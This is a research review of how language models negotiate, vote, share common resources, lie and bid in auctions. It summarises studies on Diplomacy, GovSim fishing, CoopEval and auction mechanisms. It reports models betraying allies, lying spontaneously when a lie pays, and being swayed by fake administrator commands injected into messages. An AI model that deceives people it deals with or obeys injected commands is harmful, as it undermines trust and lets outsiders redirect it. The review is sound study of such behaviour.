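Duffy and colleagues conclude that promise-making, scheming and betrayal "emerge in general-purpose LLMs without specialized training". The claim is correct in that nobody trained these models to play Diplomacy for the experiment. But the harness gave them a lot of help. It listed their units' legal moves, the nearest enemies and the nearest supply centres to capture. The standard instructions told them to expand aggressively and avoid passive moves. After each negotiation, the harness prompted the model to label every other power on a scale from enemy to ally and to state which agreed moves it intended to carry out, which reminded it every round that it could break its agreements.

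Instructions also strongly affected play. With more aggressive prompts, the share of Mistral-Small's orders telling units to stay put fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, and Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France instead of three. To show that betrayal emerges by itself, researchers would have to remove the question about keeping agreements and the advice to expand, then see whether models still betray their allies. The differences between models are more convincing because every model in the main comparison used the same harness.

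Models can also win allies without appealing to their interests. In another experiment, the model playing Turkey had to win over the other powers, which were all played by Mistral-Small and regarded Turkey as an enemy. Lies improved a power's attitude in 11% of attempts, while fake administrator commands inserted in messages did so in 31%. Like the prompt injection in the MIT bargaining competition, the fake commands worked because the target model was ready to follow instructions.

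### How models and people negotiate

In December 2025, Li and colleagues compared the negotiating styles of humans and models. They sorted messages into eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. In human games, players who used these tactics tended to gain more supply centres in the same year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Both correlations are modest, and they may arise because players in good positions have more to discuss and more partners willing to talk.

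The researchers then had three small models write replies at 1,000 points in human games. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, came closest to the human mix of tactics. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it, particularly in discussing moves and sharing information. All three differed from people in how they offered reassurance and personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought all three closer to the human style. Li and colleagues did not test whether this training helped the models win more games, so the models may have learned to sound like good allies without getting better at choosing or keeping allies.

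More recent models have played Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret team tries to kill the other players before they can identify and execute its leader. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) found that the models coordinated inventive bluffs but were still limited in long-range planning. The game assigns the teams at the start, so players never have to choose their partners or decide whether to desert them.

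### Votes in a committee

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested a setup closer to the division of 100. Three representatives, all played by the same model, each try to get the most for their own group. One requests a plan, another chooses one plan to put to a vote, and then all three vote on it. If the vote fails, each group gets a fallback payoff. These were the options in one game.

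| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer chose | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

This game required all three votes, so the proposal failed when the requesting party voted no. The proposer got 41, when it could have had 57 from the other compromise. Its choice would have been shrewd under majority rule, because the proposer and the third party both stood to gain and could have outvoted the requesting party.

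Qwen3-Next-80B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, made this mistake in most of its games. In 60 games that required unanimity, it proposed a plan that helped everyone only six times. Two of the four options in each game would have helped everyone, so choosing at random would have worked about half the time. Yet as a voter, the same model approved every plan that helped all three groups and rejected every plan that harmed its own. As proposer, it didn't use the fact that another representative would also reject a plan that harmed their group. In the five-party talks that Sarker and colleagues studied, by contrast, the problem was often that voters rejected acceptable deals.

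Ali then showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, and the number of successful proposals rose from 6 to 31. The proposer could have succeeded every time by always picking a plan marked with a three. The improvement doesn't prove that the model was predicting votes, since it may just have been picking the higher number.

GPT-4.1 played a separate set of games under both voting rules. Where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, the veto protected the minority, but only two proposals passed, both of which helped everyone. Each menu contained a compromise that would have helped all three groups, but under unanimity the proposers put it to a vote only twice.

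A voter can also influence the result by misreporting its preferences. Suppose five people choose among A, B and C, the candidate with the most votes wins, and A wins any tie. Two people vote for A and two for B. The fifth prefers C to B and B to A. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so A wins, while a vote for B elects B. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when three or more candidates can win, every voting rule that doesn't use chance or let one fixed voter decide the result will sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting its preferences.

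Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, built a test from 600 small elections in which a program checks every ballot the model could cast. A false ballot can help in exactly half of them. Their June 2026 paper reports scores for simple reference programs but not for language models. A program that votes at random finds a helpful false ballot in 22% of the elections that allow one, and casts a false ballot in 93% of those where none can help. The second measure counts a false ballot as attempted manipulation even if it changes nothing, such as when a voter swaps its third and fourth choices in an election where only first choices count.

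### Coalition talks in Flanders

In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. The real talks produced a government of the nationalist N-VA, the Christian Democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. The researchers trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 27B on each party's manifesto and taught it to prefer partisan answers to neutral ones. In the simulation, each party's agent could look up passages from its manifesto. Another agent played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks, and drafted an agreement over four rounds on each of 22 topics.

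Another language model then compared the results with the real coalition agreement. Across three simulations, 9.9% of the simulated provisions appeared in full in the real agreement, 35.9% appeared in part and 54.2% were absent. Many of the absent provisions contained invented budgets, deadlines or institutions. The match was best in education, where 23.2% of provisions appeared in full, and among the worst in finance, where 1.1% did.

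Some of this resemblance could come from training data. Gemma 3 dates from 2025, so its training text may have included the 2019 agreement and years of news about it. Van Mulders and colleagues did not test for this. The low rate of full matches suggests that the agents weren't simply reproducing the agreement, but they could still have drawn on its general direction.

The resemblance could also arise with no memory of the real agreement and little negotiation. The agents worked from the manifestos of the three parties that wrote that agreement, on a list of topics taken from it, so copying promises from the manifestos would have produced some matches. Provisions taken unchanged from a manifesto appeared in full in the real agreement 13.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for provisions the agents invented during the talks. Provisions that combined several parties' proposals appeared in full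 slightly more often, 14.2% of the time, and also had more partial matches. That is the best sign that the negotiation added something, but the difference is small, and the researchers have not yet checked the model's labels against human judgement.

The simulation also leaves out how the coalition forms, because the researchers chose the three partners in advance. They measured each party's influence by tracing provisions back to the manifestos, which gave the N-VA 40%, CD&V 32% and Open Vld 28%. The parties rank in the same order by seats, but the design favoured the N-VA. In early tests, an untrained formateur had favoured moderate parties, so the researchers made the N-VA's own model the formateur. They also gave it every party's Banzhaf index, so it didn't have to work out which parties were powerful.

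The model would have had to work out each party's leverage from the seat numbers. The three parties held 35, 19 and 16 of the parliament's 124 seats, or 70 together, and a majority takes 63. If any one of them had left, the other two would have fallen short of a majority, so all three were equally pivotal within this coalition. Any extra leverage the N-VA had from its size depended on the other parties it could have governed with, which took no part in the simulated talks.

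Van Mulders and colleagues suggest running the simulation with different manifestos or partners, which would help separate reasoning from recall. If Open Vld's manifesto contained the opposite tax policy, or a fourth party offered the N-VA a majority without CD&V, a model reasoning about the parties' interests should change the terms accordingly. If the model was instead recalling what happened in 2019, it would tend to produce the same agreement again.

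## What do models do when private gain harms the group?

In one-off dilemmas, recent models told to maximise their own payoff nearly always choose private gain. When several models share a resource over many rounds, they often take so much so early that they hurt themselves as well as the group. A model that chooses private gain may have understood the incentives and acted on them, or it may have missed its own longer-run interest or the group's. The results of many experiments fit both explanations, so the most useful experiments are those where a clever selfish player and a short-sighted one would act differently. None of the studies described here tested a GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 model.

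### A shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a test in which five agents, all copies of the same language model, fish the same lake. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and reveals them, and the agents then discuss what happened. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and never recovers. A full run lasts 12 months.

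The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. At that rate, each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If the agents instead empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons and nothing afterwards.

Suppose the other four agents take 10 tons each per month for as long as the lake stays full. An agent that cares only about its own catch but looks ahead will also hold back, because it can catch 120 tons over twelve months by taking 10 a month. If it took the remaining 60 tons in the first month, it would end the fishing for everyone, including itself. If it knows that the twelfth month is the last, it can take 10 tons for eleven months and then 60, for a total of 170. An agent that cares about the group holds back even in that final month. A short-sighted agent overfishes from the start.

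Restraint benefits a selfish agent only if the others also show restraint. Below the lake's limit, a ton left in the water becomes two tons the next month, but if five agents share those two tons equally, the agent that left the fish gets back only 0.4 of a ton. An agent that expects the others to empty the lake does best by taking as much as it can. A known end date can also undermine restraint. If everyone plans to empty the lake in month 12, each can expect about 20 tons then. A selfish agent would rather take 60 tons in month 11 than take 10 that month and 20 the next, so it takes the fish early. The same reasoning then applies to month 10 and each month before it.

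### How models fish

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent stories about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the others failed every time. Agents running on Llama-3-70B always destroyed the resource in the first month and earned 20 units each, a sixth of what they would have earned with restraint.

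That result alone doesn't prove short-sightedness, because each agent might have expected the others to be greedy. Two further tests strengthen the case for short-sightedness. In one, the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a certain amount. The groups then survived four months longer on average. The sentence doesn't ask the agents to be kind, so they seem to have been overlooking this consequence. However, it also gave all five agents the same number to aim for, which may have helped them coordinate.

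In the other test, the researchers asked each model how much it would harvest, with no discussion. Even the best models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Differences in this score accounted for 92% of the variation in how long each model's groups survived. Discussion made up for some of this weakness, since overuse rose by 22% when the researchers prevented the four most successful models from talking.

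### Bosses and kings

A cleaner test is a game in which one player controls what is left, because that player has less reason to fear the others' greed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts such a game from a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and each can take up to $30 per round. What remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains.

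In the version with equal power, all four choose at the same time. A boss has the same $30 limit as the others but chooses last, after seeing what they took. A king also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

Borah tested 11 models, with five runs of each version. The proportion of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5's groups survived every time with equal power or a boss, but never with a king. GPT-4o's groups survived every time with an honest king and 60% of the time with one who could lie.

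The payoffs suggest that a king who grabs most of the pool doesn't understand its power. If the other three each take $15, $75 is left. A king that then takes $72 earns 24 + 0.75 = 24.75, and the pool collapses. A king that takes only $15 earns 5 + 15 = 20, but the pool grows back to $120, so it would earn 240 over 12 rounds. GPT-4o-mini's results closely match the first case. Its kings took 96% of what the others left, the pool lasted one round, and the four agents earned 42 between them.

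These kings knew the rules. In a separate quiz, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every question. All six models tested scored between 92% and 96% on questions that offered a choice between taking everything now and earning more with a sustainable strategy. Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour caused the collapses, not a failure of reasoning. But selfishness can't explain a choice that loses the chooser most of its own payoff. GPT-4o-mini could work out the better strategy when asked directly, but didn't use it in the game.

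GPT-4o and o3 sometimes behaved more like a far-sighted selfish player. In the surviving runs that Borah plots, their kings took little until the final round and then took a large share. The instructions stated how many rounds remained, so the kings could wait until taking more would no longer hurt them later.

Survival is also a low standard in this game. Every $3 that an agent takes earns it 1 but lowers all four agents' payoffs by 0.75 each, so the group earns the most, 1,440 in total, when no one takes anything. When the agents had equal power, GPT-4o's groups earned 1,052 and GPT-5's earned 925, although both survived every time.

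### One-off dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model configurations on four dilemmas played only once, so there were no future rounds to overlook. The dilemmas included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, in which everyone shares the benefit of each player's contribution. The prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs from the two towns' table with 1 added to each. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

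Earlier researchers had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Tewolde and colleagues found that the newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B) nearly always defected, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4o, from 2024, was the only model that cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so defecting was the correct answer. The models' written reasoning is consistent with following that instruction, since almost none of it mentioned trust or the welfare of the group. GPT-4o's cooperation is not clear evidence of kindness, because in some cases it recognised which action was always better for it, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", which is a sensible aim in matching pennies but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

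### Four remedies

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways, each of which can make cooperation the best choice for a selfish player.

In the repeated game, the same players had an 80% chance of another round after each one, so they could expect four more rounds on average. If both plan to cooperate until the other defects and then always defect, a player who defects now gains 1 by getting 3 instead of 2, but loses 1 in each later round, or 4 on average.

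In games with reputation, players meet a new partner each round and can see what that partner did before. A player who defects in one round may therefore meet partners in later rounds who refuse to cooperate.

A mediator is a trusted third party that can choose on a player's behalf, following a plan that everyone knows. Suppose the plan is to cooperate if both players delegate their choice and to defect if only one does. A player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If the partner defects, the mediator also defects, so the player does as well by delegating as by defecting.

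A contract changes the payoffs by requiring payments between the players. If anyone who defects must pay the other player 2, a lone defector gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the lone cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. Whatever the other player does, a player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

The table shows how far each rule raised average payoffs, on a scale from universal defection (0%) to universal cooperation (100%). The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common. The researchers didn't calculate this for reputation.

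| Rule | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' own past actions | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with longer chains of past partners | 23% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these approaches can support full cooperation. Contracts and mediation probably worked best because they leave players less to judge. Under repetition or reputation, each player has to guess whether others will return a favour. A player who sees that a new partner defected last time also has to decide whether that partner was being selfish or punishing a defector. The models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations under reputation, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

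With a contract or mediator, one good proposal can solve the problem for everyone. The models wrote and voted on the proposals themselves. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Once a good contract was in force, players did better by cooperating. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when doing so was in their interest, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts. The gap disappeared as more successful models replaced those two models.

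In the experiment, the program enforced every contract payment, an advantage that may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Contracts also require something that one party can transfer to another. For example, a town can pay its neighbour for a cleaner lake, but a person may have no payment that would make up for a broken friendship.

### High-stakes stories

The same incentives can produce different choices when they are presented in a story. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits.

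Fifteen models, each playing against itself, chose the actions with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, 57% in stag hunts and 77% in Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash. The rate varied far more between models than between games. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

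Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of choices that were best for all by 10.6 percentage points in prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken. With no story, models made the selfish choice in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs had the same structure in every version, so much of the cooperation depended on how the researchers presented the problem. A model that cooperates in the story but defects when given only numbers may be giving weight to the welfare of the people in the story, or it may not have recognised the game. The written reasoning of four models suggests that concern for others played a part, since it mentioned the welfare of all parties more often when the models reached the best joint outcome.

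The option that is best for everyone is not always good advice for a client. If the minister's rival accelerates, accepting the limits gives the minister the worst possible result. When different models played each other, the average score fell by six points, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the loss.

Cobben and colleagues also tested five rule changes on six of the models by describing each one in the stories. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of choices that were best for all by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. Binding agreements raised it by only 3 points. Unlike the contracts in CoopEval, these agreements fixed the players' actions without changing the payoffs.

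In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with binding agreements and 26% with messages. A driver who is sure that the other will swerve does best by going straight, and the models often did this when the other promised to swerve. Each worked out its best response to the other's promise but did not anticipate that the other would reason the same way.

### When selfishness is also wrong

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, changed the moral stakes more directly. They had nine models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game, first with a neutral story and then with one in which defecting meant breaking a contract, violating users' privacy or polluting. In the privacy story, two companies compete for, say, 100 new users a month. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets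 75 and its rival 25. If both violate it, a scandal cuts the total to 60, or 30 each.

The researchers didn't give the models a goal. In the main tests, the opponent was a simple program that either always cooperated or always defected, so a model could not win future cooperation by cooperating itself, and defecting always gave it a higher payoff. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, counting partial contributions in the public goods game.

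| Model | Neutral story | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more when defecting was wrong, even though it lowered their payoffs. GPT-4o went from earning 80% of the available payoff to 32%. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B earned almost the maximum in the neutral games, so they clearly understood which choices earned the most, and they mostly kept making those choices when it meant cheating a partner or harming the public. Their defection in the moral games is therefore better evidence of a disposition than of a failure to understand the game. But the moral stories also describe different people and actions, so some of the change may come from the wording.

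### Leaders and laws

Groups of people often protect shared resources by choosing leaders or making rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Candidates proposed policies, the other agents voted, and the winner's policy guided that round's fishing, though agents could still catch as much as they liked. The researchers assigned the candidates personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive.

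Groups with elected leaders caught 55% more fish in total than groups with no leader and survived more than twice as long. They also did better on average than groups with a fixed leader, but the fixed-leader average includes some very bad leaders. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, groups with a fixed competitive leader caught 101 units and soon collapsed, while groups with elected leaders caught 179. Groups whose fixed leader cared about both its own catch and the group's did best, with 221, and shared the catch more equally. Elections therefore helped mainly by letting voters avoid bad leaders. Voters usually chose candidates who favoured the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

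The comparison with leaderless groups is less convincing because those groups contained only neutral agents, while the elected groups included candidates told to care about others. Some of the improvement may come from these personalities rather than from leadership. To separate the effects, researchers would need to put the same personalities in groups without leaders.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) let agents write binding laws. It used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needed 7 fish per round or had to use its savings, and an agent whose savings ran out left the game permanently. Agents proposed laws as short programs, which a checker tested before the group voted. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

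When the lake could supply more than everyone needed, 75% of groups with laws lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws. This difference could be due to chance once Rehm allows for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the five agents needed 35 fish, but the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28, exactly enough for four, so expelling one agent could save the rest. Only 2.5% of groups with laws succeeded, and none without laws did.

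The agents often proposed the harsh solution of expelling a member, but they rarely adopted it. Across all versions, 17% of proposed laws would have expelled a member named in the preview, and only 1.6% of those passed. Many voters were protecting themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own expulsion laws 85% of the time when the law removed another agent and 3% of the time when it removed the proposer. How a law was presented also mattered. When Rehm put versions of one law to repeated votes, 8% of votes were in favour if the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% if the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. The difference remained when voters were shown the full program.

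Turning on the models' extended reasoning raised success in the harshest version from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every successful group succeeded by removing members. A shared reserve of 100 fish raised success by the same amount, but nearly all of those groups kept all five agents by sharing the reserve. More reasoning can therefore help a group survive when survival depends on planning ahead, even though it leads to defection in a one-off dilemma, where defection pays.

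### Lying before play

A model can also harm others by misleading them before they choose. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), a preregistered study, tested eight models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Mixtral families. In the main condition, the model secretly chose A or B in a game of matching pennies, then sent the other player a message before that player chose. The instructions did not suggest lying. A message counted as a lie if it named the option the model had not chosen.

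Each model played 144 times in each condition. This table gives the number of lies for four of them.

| Model | Message before the other player chooses | Message after the other player has chosen | All payoffs zero | With a reminder that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 25 | 32 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

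A lie can help only if the other player has yet to choose and the payoffs differ. Five of the eight models, including the first three in the table, lied significantly more when both conditions held. Random mistakes should have been about as common whatever the order of play, so these models were responding to the incentives, although Llama 3 70B still lied in 17% of games where its message came too late to matter. The reminder stopped GPT-4 Turbo from lying, even though it didn't change what a model could gain by lying. It did not significantly reduce how often Llama 3 70B lied.

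## Can models follow and design rules under which honesty pays?

Recent models usually report honestly when a rule makes honesty the best choice, although unfamiliar wording of the same rule can mislead some of them. There is much less evidence that models can design such rules, or that a compromise written by a model would still work if the parties lied about what they want. None of the studies of auctions, matching or mediation described here tested a GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 model.

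Taylor and Bergen reminded models that lying is wrong, which worked on some but not others. An incentive-compatible mechanism doesn't need such a reminder, because under its rules participants have nothing to gain by lying.

### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 90 and the highest rival bid is 80. If she bids 90, she wins, pays 80 and gains 10. If she shades her bid (bids below her value) to 75, she doesn't get the painting and gains nothing. Now suppose the highest rival bid is 95. If she bids 100, she wins but pays 95 for something worth 90 to her, so she loses 5. If she had honestly bid 90, she would have lost the auction and paid nothing.

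The same reasoning works for any rival bid *r*. If *r* is below 90, she wins the painting at a price of *r* and gains 90 − *r* by bidding above *r*, and gains nothing by bidding below it. If *r* is above 90, she loses *r* − 90 by bidding above *r* and loses nothing by bidding below it. A bid of 90 gives the better result in both cases. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she never has to guess what the others will do.

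The second-price auction is therefore strategy-proof, a strong form of incentive compatibility in which honesty is a best response whatever the others do. Some other mechanisms make honesty a best response only if everyone else is honest too.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so a bidder who values the item at 90 and honestly bids 90 gains nothing even if she wins. Suppose there are three bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of her value. If the two rivals do this, a bid of *b* beats both with a probability proportional to *b*². The expected gain of a bidder with value *v* is then proportional to (*v* − *b*)*b*², which is highest when *b* = 2*v*/3. With a value of 90, she should bid 60. Comparing a model's bids in the two auctions is a useful test, since a model that bids equally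 far below its value in both is not responding to the rules.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, described earlier, implies that voting over three or more options generally has no equivalent of the second-price auction. The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. It doesn't show that lies often benefit voters, or that voters will find the ones that do. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help that option.

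Auctions avoid the problem because bidders can have only a limited range of preferences. A bidder cares only about whether she gets the item and what she pays, while voters all have to live with the same result. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) therefore warns that proofs about single-item auctions guarantee less than the claim that mechanism design solves incentive problems might suggest.

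### Do models bid honestly?

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2026) compares five models with people in seven auction settings. Each auction had three bidders, all running on the same model and told to maximise expected profit. The human results are approximate because the researchers reconstructed them to fit averages from published laboratory experiments.

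Some of the settings were clock auctions, in which the price rises step by step and bidders drop out. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out. The result is the same as in a second-price auction if everyone stays in until the price reaches their value. Bidders can see others drop out in an open clock auction but not in a closed one.

The table shows the average distance between the actual bid and the theoretically correct one, as a percentage of the average correct bid. Dashes mark cases with fewer than 30 usable bids. In the last three rows, the bidders' values had a shared component, so a bidder with a high value could expect the others' values to be high too.

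| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 38.2 |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | – | 1.3 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | – | – | 5.7 | 0.8 | – |

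Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and smaller errors with a clock than with sealed bids. When the rows are compared in pairs by size of error, GPT-4o's order matches people's in eight of the ten pairs. The small Llama model made larger errors in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, made almost no errors with sealed bids. In the clock auctions, it announced the best strategy at the start instead of deciding at each price, so the researchers recorded no bids.

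But the models often erred in the opposite direction from people. In the basic second-price auction, about 92% of people's dishonest bids were above their value. Among bids that clearly missed the value, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were below it. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid. A seller could use these models to predict which of two auction rules would confuse people more, but not whether people would bid too high or too low.

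GPT-4o did respond to some rules. In a simulated online auction that ended at a fixed time, GPT-4o bidders placed 63% of the decisive bids in the final period, when rivals had no chance to respond. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, the share fell to 7%. People also bid late more often on eBay, where auctions end at a fixed time, than they did in early Amazon auctions, where late bids extended the auction.

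### Why models underbid

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) examined the short plans that models wrote before bidding. They chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B because these models still make mistakes. The most common plan in a second-price auction was to bid just below one's value to keep a profit margin. This strategy makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid.

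GPT-4o applied this plan under every payment rule, though it suits only first-price auctions. It planned to shade its bid in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions. With three bidders, the correct bid is two thirds of the value in a first-price auction, the full value in a second-price auction and, in equilibrium, twice the value in a third-price auction, where the winner pays the lowest bid. GPT-4o bid 82%, 88% and 88% of its value, respectively.

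A clock auction makes the right choice easier to see. Suppose the price has reached 50 and the item is worth 90 to a bidder. She gets nothing if she leaves now, and the worst that can happen if she stays is that she leaves later with nothing. The economist Shengwu Li calls an auction obviously strategy-proof when the worst result of the right choice is at least as good as the best result of deviating from it. Sealed bids lack this property. A bid of 75 could gain up to 90 if the others bid nothing, while a bid of 90 might gain nothing, so she has to compare the two bids case by case to see that 90 is never worse.

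When the auction used a clock, all four models' average bids moved closer to their values. Values ranged from $0 to $49. Gemma went from bidding an average of $5.30 below its value to $0.30 below, and GPT-4o went from $3.30 below to $0.50 below. The bidders couldn't see when others dropped out, so the clock gave them no extra information.

### Which kinds of help work?

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bids and added different advice to the instructions. They ran a parallel test on matching, where each model played a student and ranked four schools under a rule that makes honest ranking the best strategy. The table gives averages over the four models. The belief prompts for matching come from the May 2026 version of the study, *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*.

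| Added to the instructions | Distance of bid from value | Pairs of schools in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| What happens in each case | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| Why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| A question about what others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| A question about what others expect you to do | $3.87 | 9.1% |

Laying out the cases cut errors by more than half in both tasks. The auction text said that if the bidder's bid is highest, she wins and pays the second-highest bid, and otherwise she pays nothing. It also pointed out that her bid doesn't affect the price, and this hint may explain part of the improvement. Asking models to reason about the worst case for each bid, without laying out the cases, made them discuss worst cases far more but didn't clearly improve their bids.

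Questions about other people's beliefs mostly increased the models' errors. Gemma's error rate in matching rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when the researchers asked it what others expected it to do. Asking models to plan for rejections by schools also raised the average error, from 4.2% to as much as 7.8%. Zhu and colleagues conclude in the May version that the models misdirect their reasoning rather than lack the ability to reason. The models were trying to outguess rivals whose behaviour made no difference to the best choice.

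This finding applies only to rules that make others' behaviour irrelevant. In the Battle of the Sexes, where a player has to match the other's choice, GPT-4 did better when researchers asked it to predict that choice first. A prompt to think about opponents may therefore help or hurt depending on the situation, and a model has to work out which one it is in.

The auction effects are also less certain than the averages suggest. After a correction for the 20 prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried, the benefits of the two helpful prompts in the table fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The harm from asking what others will do remained significant, but none of the three effects was significant in a stricter test that treated each of the four models as a single observation.

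When the instructions explained why honesty was safe, the models' bids improved, but none of the 600 plans they then wrote repeated the reason. Anyone who judged the models by their explanations would have missed the improvement. The models may have understood the reason but left it out because the researchers had asked for at most 50 words.

More capable models hardly needed the help. Bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the models' true values by only 3 cents on average. Many of their plans included a formal argument that an honest bid can't do worse than any other bid.

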